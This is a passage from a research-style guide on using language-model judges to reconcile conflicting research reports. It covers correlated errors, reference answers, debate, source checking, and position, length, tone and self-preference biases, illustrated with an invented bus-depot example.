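But a match on a specific figure means little if both writers took it from the same source. Suppose m is 0.2 and r is 0.4, so the expected number of false agreements among the 14 is about 0.4. If 5 of the 14 come from shared sources that are right 80% of the time, the expected number rises to about 1.3, mostly from those 5. A second judgement on the same material may not help. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than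 half the time, both when they took a majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

Agreement is also weaker evidence for judgements than for facts. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compares how three models and human experts labelled students' mistakes in 100 items from maths tutoring sessions. The models agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.76 to 0.78) but less well with the human consensus (0.52 to 0.60). The two human raters had agreed with each other at only about 0.59 before they settled their differences. The models were therefore about as close to the consensus as the raters had been to each other, but their close agreement made the labels look more certain than they were.

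Models can also share a bias. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave similar scores to diagnoses, but were consistently stricter than panels of doctors. Averaging their scores could not remove that bias. Likewise, if both bus reports rely on optimistic trials, the true maintenance saving may be below both of their figures, 20% and 35%.

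Disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement, as *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) argues from tests of models on software tasks. In a real conflict, at least one report must be wrong, but conflicts reveal only some of the mistakes. With a = 0.8, report A should have about 4 mistakes among its 20 paired claims. At r = 0.4, report B would contradict about 2 of them if m is 1, and 3 or 4 if m is 0.2. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activations, a second model's disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's mistakes.

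## Settling a conflict between the reports

An agreement map shows that two claims conflict but not which is right. For each of the four conflicts in the invented bus example, the judge can answer from its own knowledge, weigh the two reports' arguments, open the sources they cite, search for new evidence, or leave the conflict open. The first two options take the least work and are the least reliable.

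### Answering from the judge's own knowledge

A judge model can settle a conflict immediately if it already has the correct answer. But disputed questions are probably harder on average than other questions, because two capable writers tend to disagree where the answer is hard to find.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether a judge can grade a question that it cannot answer. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in maths, reasoning, business and finance, and three analysts marked each answer right or wrong. Judge models then received pairs of one right and one wrong answer and had to pick the right one. This is much like a conflict in which exactly one report is right. The judges' agreement with the analysts, measured by kappa, depended heavily on whether the judge had answered the same question correctly itself:

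| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |

When GPT-4o had the answer wrong, grading against that answer made its verdicts worse. A correct reference closed most of the gap. Answers that GPT-4o had written and people had confirmed worked about as well as human-written ones, so correctness mattered more than who wrote the reference. A slightly wrong reference could lead to worse verdicts than no reference at all. Such references are easy to produce. In a widely used older test, Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers they checked, all written by GPT-4, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave a triangle an area of zero instead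 of 3. A judge that works out its own answer about the depot's grid connection could also get it wrong and then mark both reports against that answer.

A much newer judge than GPT-4o has the same weakness. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had Claude Opus 5.5 grade 4,530 answers to 755 questions about solar-cell research, such as the median efficiency of a certain type of cell. They computed the right answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Opus reached a kappa of 0.98 when it was given those answers, but only 0.56 when it wasn't. Without them, it accepted 11% of the wrong answers and rejected 31% of the right ones, and its verdicts on comparisons between materials and trends over several years were no better than chance. Models are unlikely to remember such figures, so the result applies better to obscure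 local facts, such as a depot's grid connection, than to well-known ones.

### Judging a long analysis with and without the answer

The answers in those two studies were short. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested judges on texts closer in length to a research report. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, contains 1,966 outputs labeled by human experts, with an average length of about 9,250 tokens. Two of its six datasets are research reports. The others cover scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and systematic medical reviews.

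The judges were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3-32B (with and without its reasoning mode). Each worked in four settings: with only the task and the text, with a rubric (a list of criteria) added, with reference material added, and with both added. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with references, agreed with the experts 67% of the time on average.

In the reasoning dataset, the judge decides whether a long analysis reached the right answer:

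| Judge | No aids | With reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 80% |
| Average of all eight configurations | 55% | 82% |

Without the reference, the average judge did only slightly better than chance. The reference here is the right answer, so the judge only has to compare it with the analysis's conclusion. A judge given a folder of sources would still have to interpret them, so the improvement is an upper estimate of what it would gain. These analyses are also shorter than the others in the benchmark, at about 3,050 tokens on average, and harder than usual, since they come from cases on which strong models disagreed.

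### Weighing the two reports' arguments

A judge that weighs the arguments needs only the two reports. It can detect arithmetic errors and claims that a report contradicts elsewhere, but it may reward the fuller or more confident text. In one LongJudgeBench case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens, mostly on the general use of simulation software, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

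Judges ranked whole research reports poorly on the benchmark's larger set, which has 640 reports by four AI systems on 40 tasks. Without aids, they matched the experts' order on between 35% of pairs (GPT-4o-mini) and 51% (GLM-5.1). On the other set, 200 reports in Chinese, they matched it on 38% to 64% of pairs.

A judge can match the experts on fewer than 50% of pairs and still do better than a coin flip, because of how the benchmark counts ties. The benchmark works out each preference by comparing the two reports' scores, which can also produce a tie, and the judge is right only if its result matches the experts'. If the judge gives two reports the same score and the experts' averages differ by a tenth of a point, the judge gets that pair wrong. Refusals and prompts too long for the model also count as errors. GPT-4o-mini, for example, matched the experts on only 35% of pairs, yet its scores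 had a rank correlation of 0.35 with theirs, whereas coin flips would have a correlation of about zero.

References barely helped on these reports, raising the average from 41.8% to 42.1%. GPT-5.2 rose from 36% to 51%, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 35% to 24%. The experts had rated structure, presentation and bias and had not checked the facts in detail. References probably helped so little because they can't show whether a report is well organised, so they gave the judge more to read but no criteria to apply. Rubrics provide those criteria, and they raised the average to 48%.

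A small study of a newer judge, GPT-5.5, had better results. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) used 10 pairs of machine-learning reports written by an automated research system. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared one pair, with five people per pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It agreed with the majority of experts on 8 of the 10 pairs.

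Ten pairs are too few to show much. A judge that guessed would match at least 8 of 10 majorities about 5% of the time, and the result is compatible with a true match rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The experts also agreed so seldom that another five people might have produced a different majority on some pairs.

In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-5.5 judge matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs of research reports (86%). This procedure gives the judge much more help. People review the criteria for each task in advance, the judge sees the passages in which the reports differ, and a second model checks the sources of claims that could change the verdict. The 86% is the score for the whole procedure, and it still measures agreement with people's preferences between reports.

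Preferring the better report is a different skill from settling a conflict. On maths problems, *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2025) found that judges consistently detected which model was better on average but largely failed when used to improve results on the task. Some arithmetic shows how a judge could do both. Suppose report A's writer is right 90% of the time and report B's 80%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Then

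only A is right = 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.4 × √(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.132

only B is right = 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.4 × √(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.032

When exactly one writer is right, it is A about 80% of the time (0.132 / 0.164). A judge that always sided with A would therefore settle most of these conflicts correctly without reading them, but it would never catch A's mistakes. Anyone measuring a judge's accuracy on conflicts should look separately at those in which B is right.

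### Letting models argue before the judge

The judge can read a debate between two models about the disputed claim instead of weighing the reports as written. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people or weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Two models defend opposing answers, and a judge decides between them.

Experiments on debate in 2024 gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, Kenton and colleagues found that debate had no consistent advantage over having the judge answer directly. Some of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge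 lacked. A judge with access to the sources can read that evidence itself.

Later work has clarified when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose a solution to a coding or logic problem and a critic agree or disagree with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was right. Adding the critic raised the judge's F1, averaged over right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, compared with having only the proposer defend its solution. One of the three had Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

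In every pairing that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so a single critique was enough. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and a claim about bus maintenance can't be checked exactly, as code and logic problems can.

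Carro and colleagues tested claims about little-known science and technology, which are closer to the content of a research report. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Human judges, about half of whom started with a mistaken belief about the topic, improved from 41% to 58%. They did not improve when a single model argued for one answer. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

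A full debate therefore seems a poor use of money for comparing two research reports. A better design has one strong model write a short critique of each disputed claim, pointing to something the judge can look up, and requires the judge to look it up before deciding.

### Opening the cited sources

The judge first checks the pages that the reports cite. It copies the relevant passage beside each claim so that a reader can see whether the passage supports the wording, number and date. This exposes misread figures, invented pages and sources about other subjects.

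If a claim cites three sources, the judge should test it against each one separately, as *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) does. Otherwise, it may overlook two irrelevant sources because the third supports the claim. The judge should also check claims without their own citations. Han and colleagues exclude only those that outside evidence cannot settle, such as remarks about the report's structure. Wu and colleagues record how much of a claim the source supports, because a page may confirm that a bus has an eight-year warranty without confirming that the warranty covers the battery.

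A source can support a claim that is false. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cited page may be out of date, disputed or chosen because it suits the argument. Checking citations can therefore rule out a claim more easily than establish one. If report A's source does not support its claim, that does not settle the conflict in B's favour, because B's claim could also be wrong.

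A judge model also cannot use a handful of passages to settle a figure that summarises hundreds of sources. In the solar-cell study, Opus 5.5 graded answers with and without the passages that the answering system had retrieved, up to eight per question. Its kappa was 0.58 with them, barely higher than the 0.56 without. Eight passages cannot show the median of several hundred results. A judge would have the same problem with the average lifetime of electric-bus batteries across Europe.

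When the reports disagree on a calculated figure, showing the judge the calculation helps more than showing it more pages. One system in the study answered by querying the database. Opus accepted 47% of that system's wrong answers without aids and 26% when it could read the queries and their results. For example, it caught a query that computed a mean instead of a median. When Opus was given the right answer, it accepted fewer than 1%, so many errors still go undetected when the judge can see only the calculation.

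### Searching afresh

A new search can find evidence that neither writer used, and it is the only option that can show both reports to be wrong when the judge doesn't already know the answer. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gives instructions for a judge that tests documents this way. The judge must not reject a claim merely because it is unfamiliar. It has to search for the specific number, date or named study, check the institution behind it, and distrust web addresses that look plausible but lead nowhere.

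Under one of those instructions, the judge should prefer the verdict "real" once it finds a real source that supports the claim. This does not suit conflicts, because both claims may have such a source, and a judge that stops at the first one will confirm whichever claim it looked up first. The judge should search for evidence both for and against each claim.

Huang and colleagues built a more thorough checker, DeepFact-Eval. It reads the whole report to understand the claim, plans several searches, summarises the documents it finds and then checks each document for details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it starts again. On their benchmark of claims from research reports, it was 14 percentage points more accurate than a general research agent used as a fact-checker and 28 points more accurate than SAFE, an older method that compares claims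 with short search extracts.

In the same study, doctoral-level specialists checked claims from AI-written reports in their own fields. Some were test claims with known answers, most of which contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists were right on only 61% of the test claims. They then reviewed disputes in which a model challenged the existing verdict and supplied evidence. After four rounds with increasingly capable models, their accuracy was 91%. Part of the rise may come from seeing the same material repeatedly, but it suggests that experts are better at deciding between two documented positions, as in a conflict with both sources attached, than at checking a single claim from scratch.

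Many of the results of a fresh search may repeat a single press release. A search also takes time, so it makes sense to run one only when the cited sources have failed to settle a conflict that could change the reader's decision. Wu and colleagues also check the cited sources first, and they limit the extra searching.

### Following one conflict to its sources

The conflict about the depot's grid connection shows how these checks fit together. All the details are invented. Both reports assume that the 120 buses charge over eight hours at night and use 180 kWh each per day. The power they need is

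120 × 180 kWh / 8 hours = 2,700 kW, or 2.7 MW

Report A cites the electricity company's online map, which gives 4 MW for the depot, and concludes that the present connection is large enough. Report B cites an engineering survey for the city, which gives 2 MW, and concludes that it is not. The arithmetic in both reports is sound, so weighing the arguments would not help. The judge's own knowledge wouldn't either, since no model is likely to have learned the capacity of one depot. The judge has to open the map and the survey, and what follows depends on what it finds there:

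| What the judge finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| The map's 4 MW belongs to another depot. | A's claim loses its support. B's claim now depends on whether the survey is current and correct. |
| The survey dates from 2021, and the company enlarged the connection to 4 MW in 2024. | A is right about the present connection. B's claim is out of date. |
| The map shows what the cable can carry, and the survey shows what the supply contract allows. | The office needs a new contract but not a new cable. Neither report's sentence is precise enough. |
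| Both sources give the contract limit for the same month. | Two real sources conflict, and opening them has not settled the matter. |

In the last case, the judge should not average the two figures. The average is 3 MW, which is above the 2.7 MW that the buses need, so it would support A's conclusion even though no source gives 3 MW. The judge should not count sources either, because five news articles that took their figure from the map add no evidence for it.

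The judge can still check how each source got its number. If the survey's appendix reproduces a page of the contract, while the map's values are marked as estimates, the survey deserves more trust. A new search might then find a more recent filing by the electricity company. If it doesn't, the contract itself would settle the question, but it is probably in the transport office's files and not on the web.

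### Leaving the conflict open

Some conflicts should stay open even after a careful search. A forecast can't be checked yet, researchers may disagree for good reasons, and a local fact may exist only in a private document. Leaving such conflicts open is honest, but it leaves work for the reader. A judge that leaves all four conflicts in the bus example open without saying why has added little to the map.

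An open entry should therefore contain both claims, the passages behind them, what the judge has already ruled out, and the evidence that would settle the conflict. For the grid connection, it would list the 4 MW and 2 MW figures with their sources, a note that both describe the contract limit, and the 2.7 MW threshold. It would end with a question for the electricity company: how much power may the depot draw at night under its present contract? The transport office can get the answer with one phone call before the city orders any buses.

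## Correcting for order, length and style

The order in which a judge reads two conflicting claims can change its verdict, and so can the length, tone and polish of the texts. Order effects are easy to measure because swapping the texts doesn't change the right answer, so a judge that changes its verdict after a swap was wrong in one of the two orders.

### Position bias and flip rate

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a text because of its position in the prompt. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the two texts swap places. A judge can have a high flip rate and almost no position bias on average.

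In an invented test, a research team collects 100 conflicts from many pairs of reports. The judge decides each conflict twice, once with report A's claim first and once with report B's claim first:

| Outcome | Conflicts | Wins for first place | Wins for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same claim wins in both orders | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Whichever claim comes first wins | 18 | 36 | 0 |
| Whichever claim comes second wins | 17 | 0 | 34 |
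| Total | 100 | 101 | 99 |

flip rate = (18 + 17) / 100 = 35%

share of wins for first place = 101 / 200 = 50.5%

The judge looks nearly neutral on average, although more than a third of its verdicts changed with the order. Published scores can hide such changes too. For example, *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which evaluates 21 judges, measures how far the first answer's share of wins is from 50%. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily be chance, but order had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the 29.

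A judge may change its verdict even when it receives the same prompt again, so order doesn't cause every flip. To correct for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, send each prompt twice and subtract the changes that repetition alone produces. If repetition changed 12 of the 100 verdicts in the invented test, order would account for about 23 of the 35 flips.

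### Why the studies disagree

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that swapping the order of two chatbot answers could reverse a judge's verdict. Judges in the early studies mostly favoured the first answer. The usual remedy, asking the judge to compare the answers in both orders, also dates from 2023. Studies from 2026 disagree about how much order still affects verdicts.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found high flip rates. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian at the same length, and four judges compared the summaries in both orders. Each judge saw 1,200 pairs and had to pick a winner. The flip rate depended on whether the article came before or after the summaries in the prompt:

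| Judge | Article first | Summaries first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 25% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53% | 33% |

In seven of these eight cases, the judge favored the summary next to the article. For example, when the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, compared with 7% when the article came last.

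Claude Haiku 4.5 did even worse in *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which also used news summaries. Its verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 of 1,000 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these, and whichever came first in only one. The prompt put the article before the summaries, so Haiku favoured the summary further from the article, and the pattern that Zarei and colleagues found is not a general rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order for only 142 pairs.

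Lukassen and colleagues found almost no position bias in five language models from 2026: Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Swapping the order of two chatbot answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the comparison in the same order did. On the same 439 pairs, the figures for two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were 37 and 21.

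The age of the models explains part of the disagreement. Lukassen and colleagues gave old and new judges the same prompts, so their comparison is good evidence that newer models are less sensitive to order. The judges with the highest flip rates in the other two studies date from 2025 or earlier.

The pairs also differed in difficulty. Zarei and colleagues used summaries that were nearly paraphrases of one another, while Lukassen and colleagues used pairs from training data in which one answer was marked as better. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six small models compare texts that people had already rated, judging school texts for readability and student essays for quality. On the readability task, GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 34% of the pairs with the closest human ratings but only 4% of those with the most distant. All the other judges also flipped more often on close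 pairs.

Judges may also flip less when they can reason before answering. Zhang and colleagues asked for a single letter, whereas Lukassen and colleagues' judges wrote a short explanation first. In the summary study, GPT-OSS-120b had the most room to reason and the lowest flip rates. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found a similar effect on multiple-choice questions, a different task from judging. When they moved the right answer between the four positions, Qwen3-235B's accuracy varied by 12.1 points if it answered directly and by 2.7 if it worked step by step. A model with a built-in reasoning mode was barely affected. English results may not hold for reports in other languages, since GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

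Finally, Zarei and colleagues count every flip, while Lukassen and colleagues leave out the share explained by repeating the same prompt. Their least consistent 2026 judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, changed about 9% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again. Adding the largest order effect, 6 points, gives a total flip rate of at most about 15%, still well below the rates in the summary study.

Research reports fall somewhere between these cases. Two capable writers often make equally plausible claims, so their conflicts resemble close pairs. Long texts may add to the difficulty. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini flipped on 78.7% of the pairs in one LongJudgeBench dataset, but that model is old. A current judge that is allowed to reason before answering will probably do much better, although none of these studies tested one on conflicts between long reports.

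The direction of the bias varies too much for a fixed adjustment to correct it. When swapping the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model favoured the first text 97% of the time on the readability task and 3% of the time on the essays. Telling the judge to ignore the order isn't enough either. Lukassen and colleagues included this instruction in every prompt they gave to eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. All eight still showed position bias.

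### Running both orders

The standard fix is to have the judge decide each conflict in both orders:

1. Label the claims "text 1" and "text 2", put each claim's source passages directly beneath it, and ask which claim the evidence supports. Allow "cannot tell" as an answer.
2. Start a new conversation and swap the two texts, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Convert the answers back into reports. "Text 1" is report A's claim in the first conversation and report B's in the second.
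4. If both answers favour the same report, keep the verdict. Otherwise, mark the conflict undecided and save both explanations for the person who checks it.

Choosing one order at random for each conflict takes less compute and prevents either report from benefiting on average, but each verdict may still depend on the order.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a single order cannot separate a judge's preference from its position bias. In simplified form, let s be the strength of its preference for A's claim and b the pull of first place. The judge's log-odds of choosing A (the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B) are then

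A first: s + b

A second: s − b

Judging in one order gives only s + b or s − b, but judging in both orders gives both s, the preference for A, and b, the pull of first place. If the judge chooses A with probability 80% when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Half their sum is s = 0.49, and half their difference is b = 0.90. The verdict flips because b is larger than s. Without the pull of first place, the judge would choose A with a probability of about 62%, too weak a preference to settle a conflict.

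This calculation needs probabilities, which typed decision models provide. Averaging a model's probabilities over the two orders also removes its position bias, and Lukassen and colleagues found that this changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. Most language-model judges return only a choice, so the practical option is to keep the verdicts that stay the same in both orders.

### What the second order costs

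Running both orders doubles the number of calls, from 4 to 8 for the four conflicts in the bus example and from 100 to 200 in the larger test. In the comparison by Lukassen and colleagues, 1,000 judgements by a 2026 language model cost between $0.31 and $7.28. At the highest price, 100 extra calls would cost 73 cents, but prompts with long source passages would cost more.

The larger burden is the time people spend on undecided conflicts. At ten minutes each, 35 conflicts take almost six hours to check. A flip rate of 15% would reduce that to two and a half hours. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) explores whether a model's internal activations in one order can predict a flip, which could make the second call unnecessary. This requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial judges don't usually have.

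A verdict that holds in both orders can still be wrong, because the judge may lack the facts or may have guessed the same way twice. Suppose it cannot tell which report is right in 70 of the 100 conflicts and guesses at random each time. About 35 of those verdicts would flip, split evenly between first and second place, much as in the invented test. The other 35 would hold by luck, and about half of them would be wrong. Asking twice in each order and keeping only unanimous verdicts would reduce the number that hold by luck from 35 to about 9, but would take four calls per conflict. The problem is smaller for a judge that always picks the same position when it is unsure, since all those verdicts flip.

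Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs do little harm when the goal is to rank many texts, because it hardly matters which of two almost equally good essays ranks higher. Across their 12 combinations of judge and text collection, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared with only 0.25 for close pairs. This argument doesn't extend to factual conflicts such as the one about the grid connection, where the city needs the right answer however close the two claims seem.

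### Letting the judge abstain

Simply allowing a tie can make verdicts depend more on order. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to the plain comparison, verdicts from the two orders disagreed more often in six of eight settings, partly because a judge would choose a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal", yet its flip rate rose from 53% to 70% when the article came first.

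The option worked better after the judge had written a separate analysis of each summary, without naming a winner. The judge then received the same two analyses in both orders and compared the summaries on four criteria. Adding the option and the separate analyses reduced disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%, compared with judging on the same criteria with neither. But the judge picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called the summaries equal in 51% to 67%. The gain in consistency therefore came largely from abstaining, and the study did not test whether the remaining verdicts were more accurate.

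When two reports conflict, the judge can first write down what the evidence shows for each claim separately, then compare the claims in both orders. This takes four calls per conflict, or 16 for the bus example. "Cannot tell" suits this task better than "Equal" because contradictory claims cannot both be true.

Narrow questions also help. With both changes in place, swapping the order typically changed the verdict in 43% of comparisons about which summary was more informative, but in only 15% about which was more faithful to the article. It is therefore safer to ask "Which figure does the contract support?" than "Which report gives the better account of the grid connection?"

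### How order could affect an agreement map

The order of the reports could affect an agreement map, even though the map has no winner. If report A comes first, the judge might write "maintenance costs fall by about 20%, though B expects more". If B comes first, it might write "maintenance costs fall by about 35%, though A expects less" in the same row. Both are accurate, but each makes the first report's figure look like the default. The judge might also adopt the first report's definitions, or go through that report's claims one by one and overlook some of the second report's.

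None of the studies named here swapped the order of two reports and compared the resulting maps, so these effects are plausible but unmeasured. The nearest evidence comes from *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), which tested six open-weight judges on scoring single texts, varying the order of the score descriptions in the prompt. An unbiased judge would choose each of the five positions 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B chose the last 17% of the time and the first 28%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral. When a prompt covered several criteria at once, their order also shifted the scores.

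A judge that labels pairs of claims chooses from a similar list: agreement, conflict, difference of degree, undecided and no match. If it tends to choose the last option, putting "no match" last could hide real conflicts. Xu and colleagues found that random orders worked about as well as a carefully balanced set. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human scores that ten orders gave, and five gave about 85%.

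The transport office can test its judge by building the map twice, reversing the order of the reports the second time. Rows that appear in both maps with the same label can stay. A conflict that appears in only one map should go to a pair-by-pair check, since dropping it could hide a real contradiction. A third map in the original order also helps, because some rows will change by chance. Each row should quote both claims, with any summary in a separate column, so that neither report's wording becomes the default.

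### Length, tone and claimed authority

Early judge models often favoured longer answers. Zarei and colleagues found a similar pattern with summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. To even out the lengths, they then limited each summary to about a tenth of the article's length, and the longer one won 57%. Some of the original advantage may have been fair, because a longer summary can include more facts.

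Lukassen and colleagues separated length from content by adding padding to answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, but the 2026 judges penalised it. All five of these newer judges were biased against the better answer when it was the padded one, so a wordy report with the right figure could lose to a concise one with the wrong figure.

Emotional tone had an even stronger effect. Lukassen and colleagues used answers rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had such a tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The tone also biased the 2026 language models. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop. Research reports are rarely angry or fearful, but one may be much more enthusiastic than the other.

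Citations can also sway a judge, sometimes against the answer that contains them. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to one of two answers. The typical typed decision model was right 66% of the time without them, 81% when the worse answer had the citation and 41% when the better one did, so it tended to favor the answer without the citation. The 2026 language models were also biased when the better answer had the citation. Distrust may have been reasonable, because the citations were fake and some were implausible. The test didn't measure how judges react to real sources.

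Other appeals to authority had little effect on the five 2026 language models. Neither a note that most people preferred one answer nor a famous model's name on an answer biased any of them, though both biased some typed decision models. These typed models cost far less than language-model judges, but anyone who uses them should remove such notes and names first.

A second judge is unlikely to solve these problems. Largely the same prompts changed the verdicts of typed decision models and the 2026 language models, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. Several judges could therefore agree because the same cue misled them all.

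### When judges share a taste for polish

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found judges agreeing with one another more than with experts on texts much closer to research reports. Researchers compared literature reviews written by people and by AI systems, without knowing who had written them. Zhao and colleagues then asked Qwen3-235B to judge 500 of the comparisons and measured its agreement with the experts and with another judge, DeepSeek-V3.2:

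| Question | Qwen and experts | Qwen and DeepSeek | Two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which covers the literature better? | 59% | 78% | 83% |
| Which supports its claims better? | 55% | 75% | 56% |
| Which has the better structure? | 60% | 75% | 64% |
| Which suggests better research? | 62% | 74% | 56% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 61% | 75% | 86% |

The experts ranked the human drafts first overall, and AI systems won only 23% of the decisive comparisons against them. Qwen ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judges share a preference for fluent, polished text.

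The evidence for a shared bias is strongest on overall usefulness, where the experts agreed with one another far more than with Qwen. On claim support and research suggestions, they agreed with one another about as little as they did with Qwen, so the judge's lower score there may reflect disagreement among the experts. The judge also received only half credit whenever the experts had no preference, which lowers the first column. Polish is a plausible explanation, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it directly by varying polish while holding content constant.

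Showing the judge similar comparisons that experts had already decided, along with research suggestions from human drafts, raised the correlation between its overall ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking from 0.47 to 0.79. A transport office is unlikely to have such material, but it can avoid much of the problem by not asking the judge which report is better.

### What splitting into claims removes

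When the judge compares separate claims instead of whole reports, some of these cues disappear:

| Cue | After splitting into claims | What to do about the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, structure and transitions | Mostly gone | Use the same format for both reports' claims. |
| Padding | Mostly gone | Limit the source passages for both claims to a similar length. |
| Total length | Survives as the number of claims | Don't treat a larger number of unique claims as a sign of quality. |
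| Polish and emotional tone | Survive in direct quotations | Compare plain restatements, and keep the quotations for checking. |
| Citations and named experts | Survive | Label the pair without them, then open the sources to settle a conflict. |
| Order | Survives | Run both orders. |

These are inferences from how each cue works, since none of the studies repeated its tests after splitting the texts into claims. The benefit also depends on how plainly the splitter restates each claim. If it copies "the remarkably efficient new buses cut maintenance costs by 35%" word for word, instead of writing "the new buses cut maintenance costs by 35%", the enthusiasm stays in the claim.

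Hedges such as "may" have to stay in the restatement. Phrases such as "according to the manufacturer" can bias the judge, but they also show where a figure came from. The splitter can move them to a separate source field, which the judge receives only after it has labelled the pair.

Equal treatment also matters when the judge settles a conflict. If report A supports its claim with two pages of engineering detail and report B supports its claim with one sentence from a contract, the judge may favour the claim with more material. Limiting the evidence for each claim to the passages that bear directly on the disputed figure reduces this risk. The judge should still be able to open the full documents when a passage leaves out a date, unit or exception.

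## Choosing a judge that does not favour one writer

A judge model may favour a report because of which model wrote it, as well as reacting to order, length and tone. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than quality explains. Family preference is the same tendency towards output from models by the judge's developer. A judge can also favour a model from another company that makes similar mistakes, and comparing company names will not reveal this bias.

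If the model that wrote report A in the invented bus example also judges the two reports and prefers its own, it is hard to tell whether the model is biased or report A is better. A strong model's reports should beat a weak model's in most comparisons, so a strong model would usually prefer its own even if it judged without bias.

### Separating bias from quality

If a question has a known answer, we can check whether a judge is right to prefer its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open-weight models judge their own answers against those of seven other models. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, when the two strongest judges preferred their own answer, it was correct at least 95% of the time in maths and 81% to 89% of the time in coding and general knowledge.

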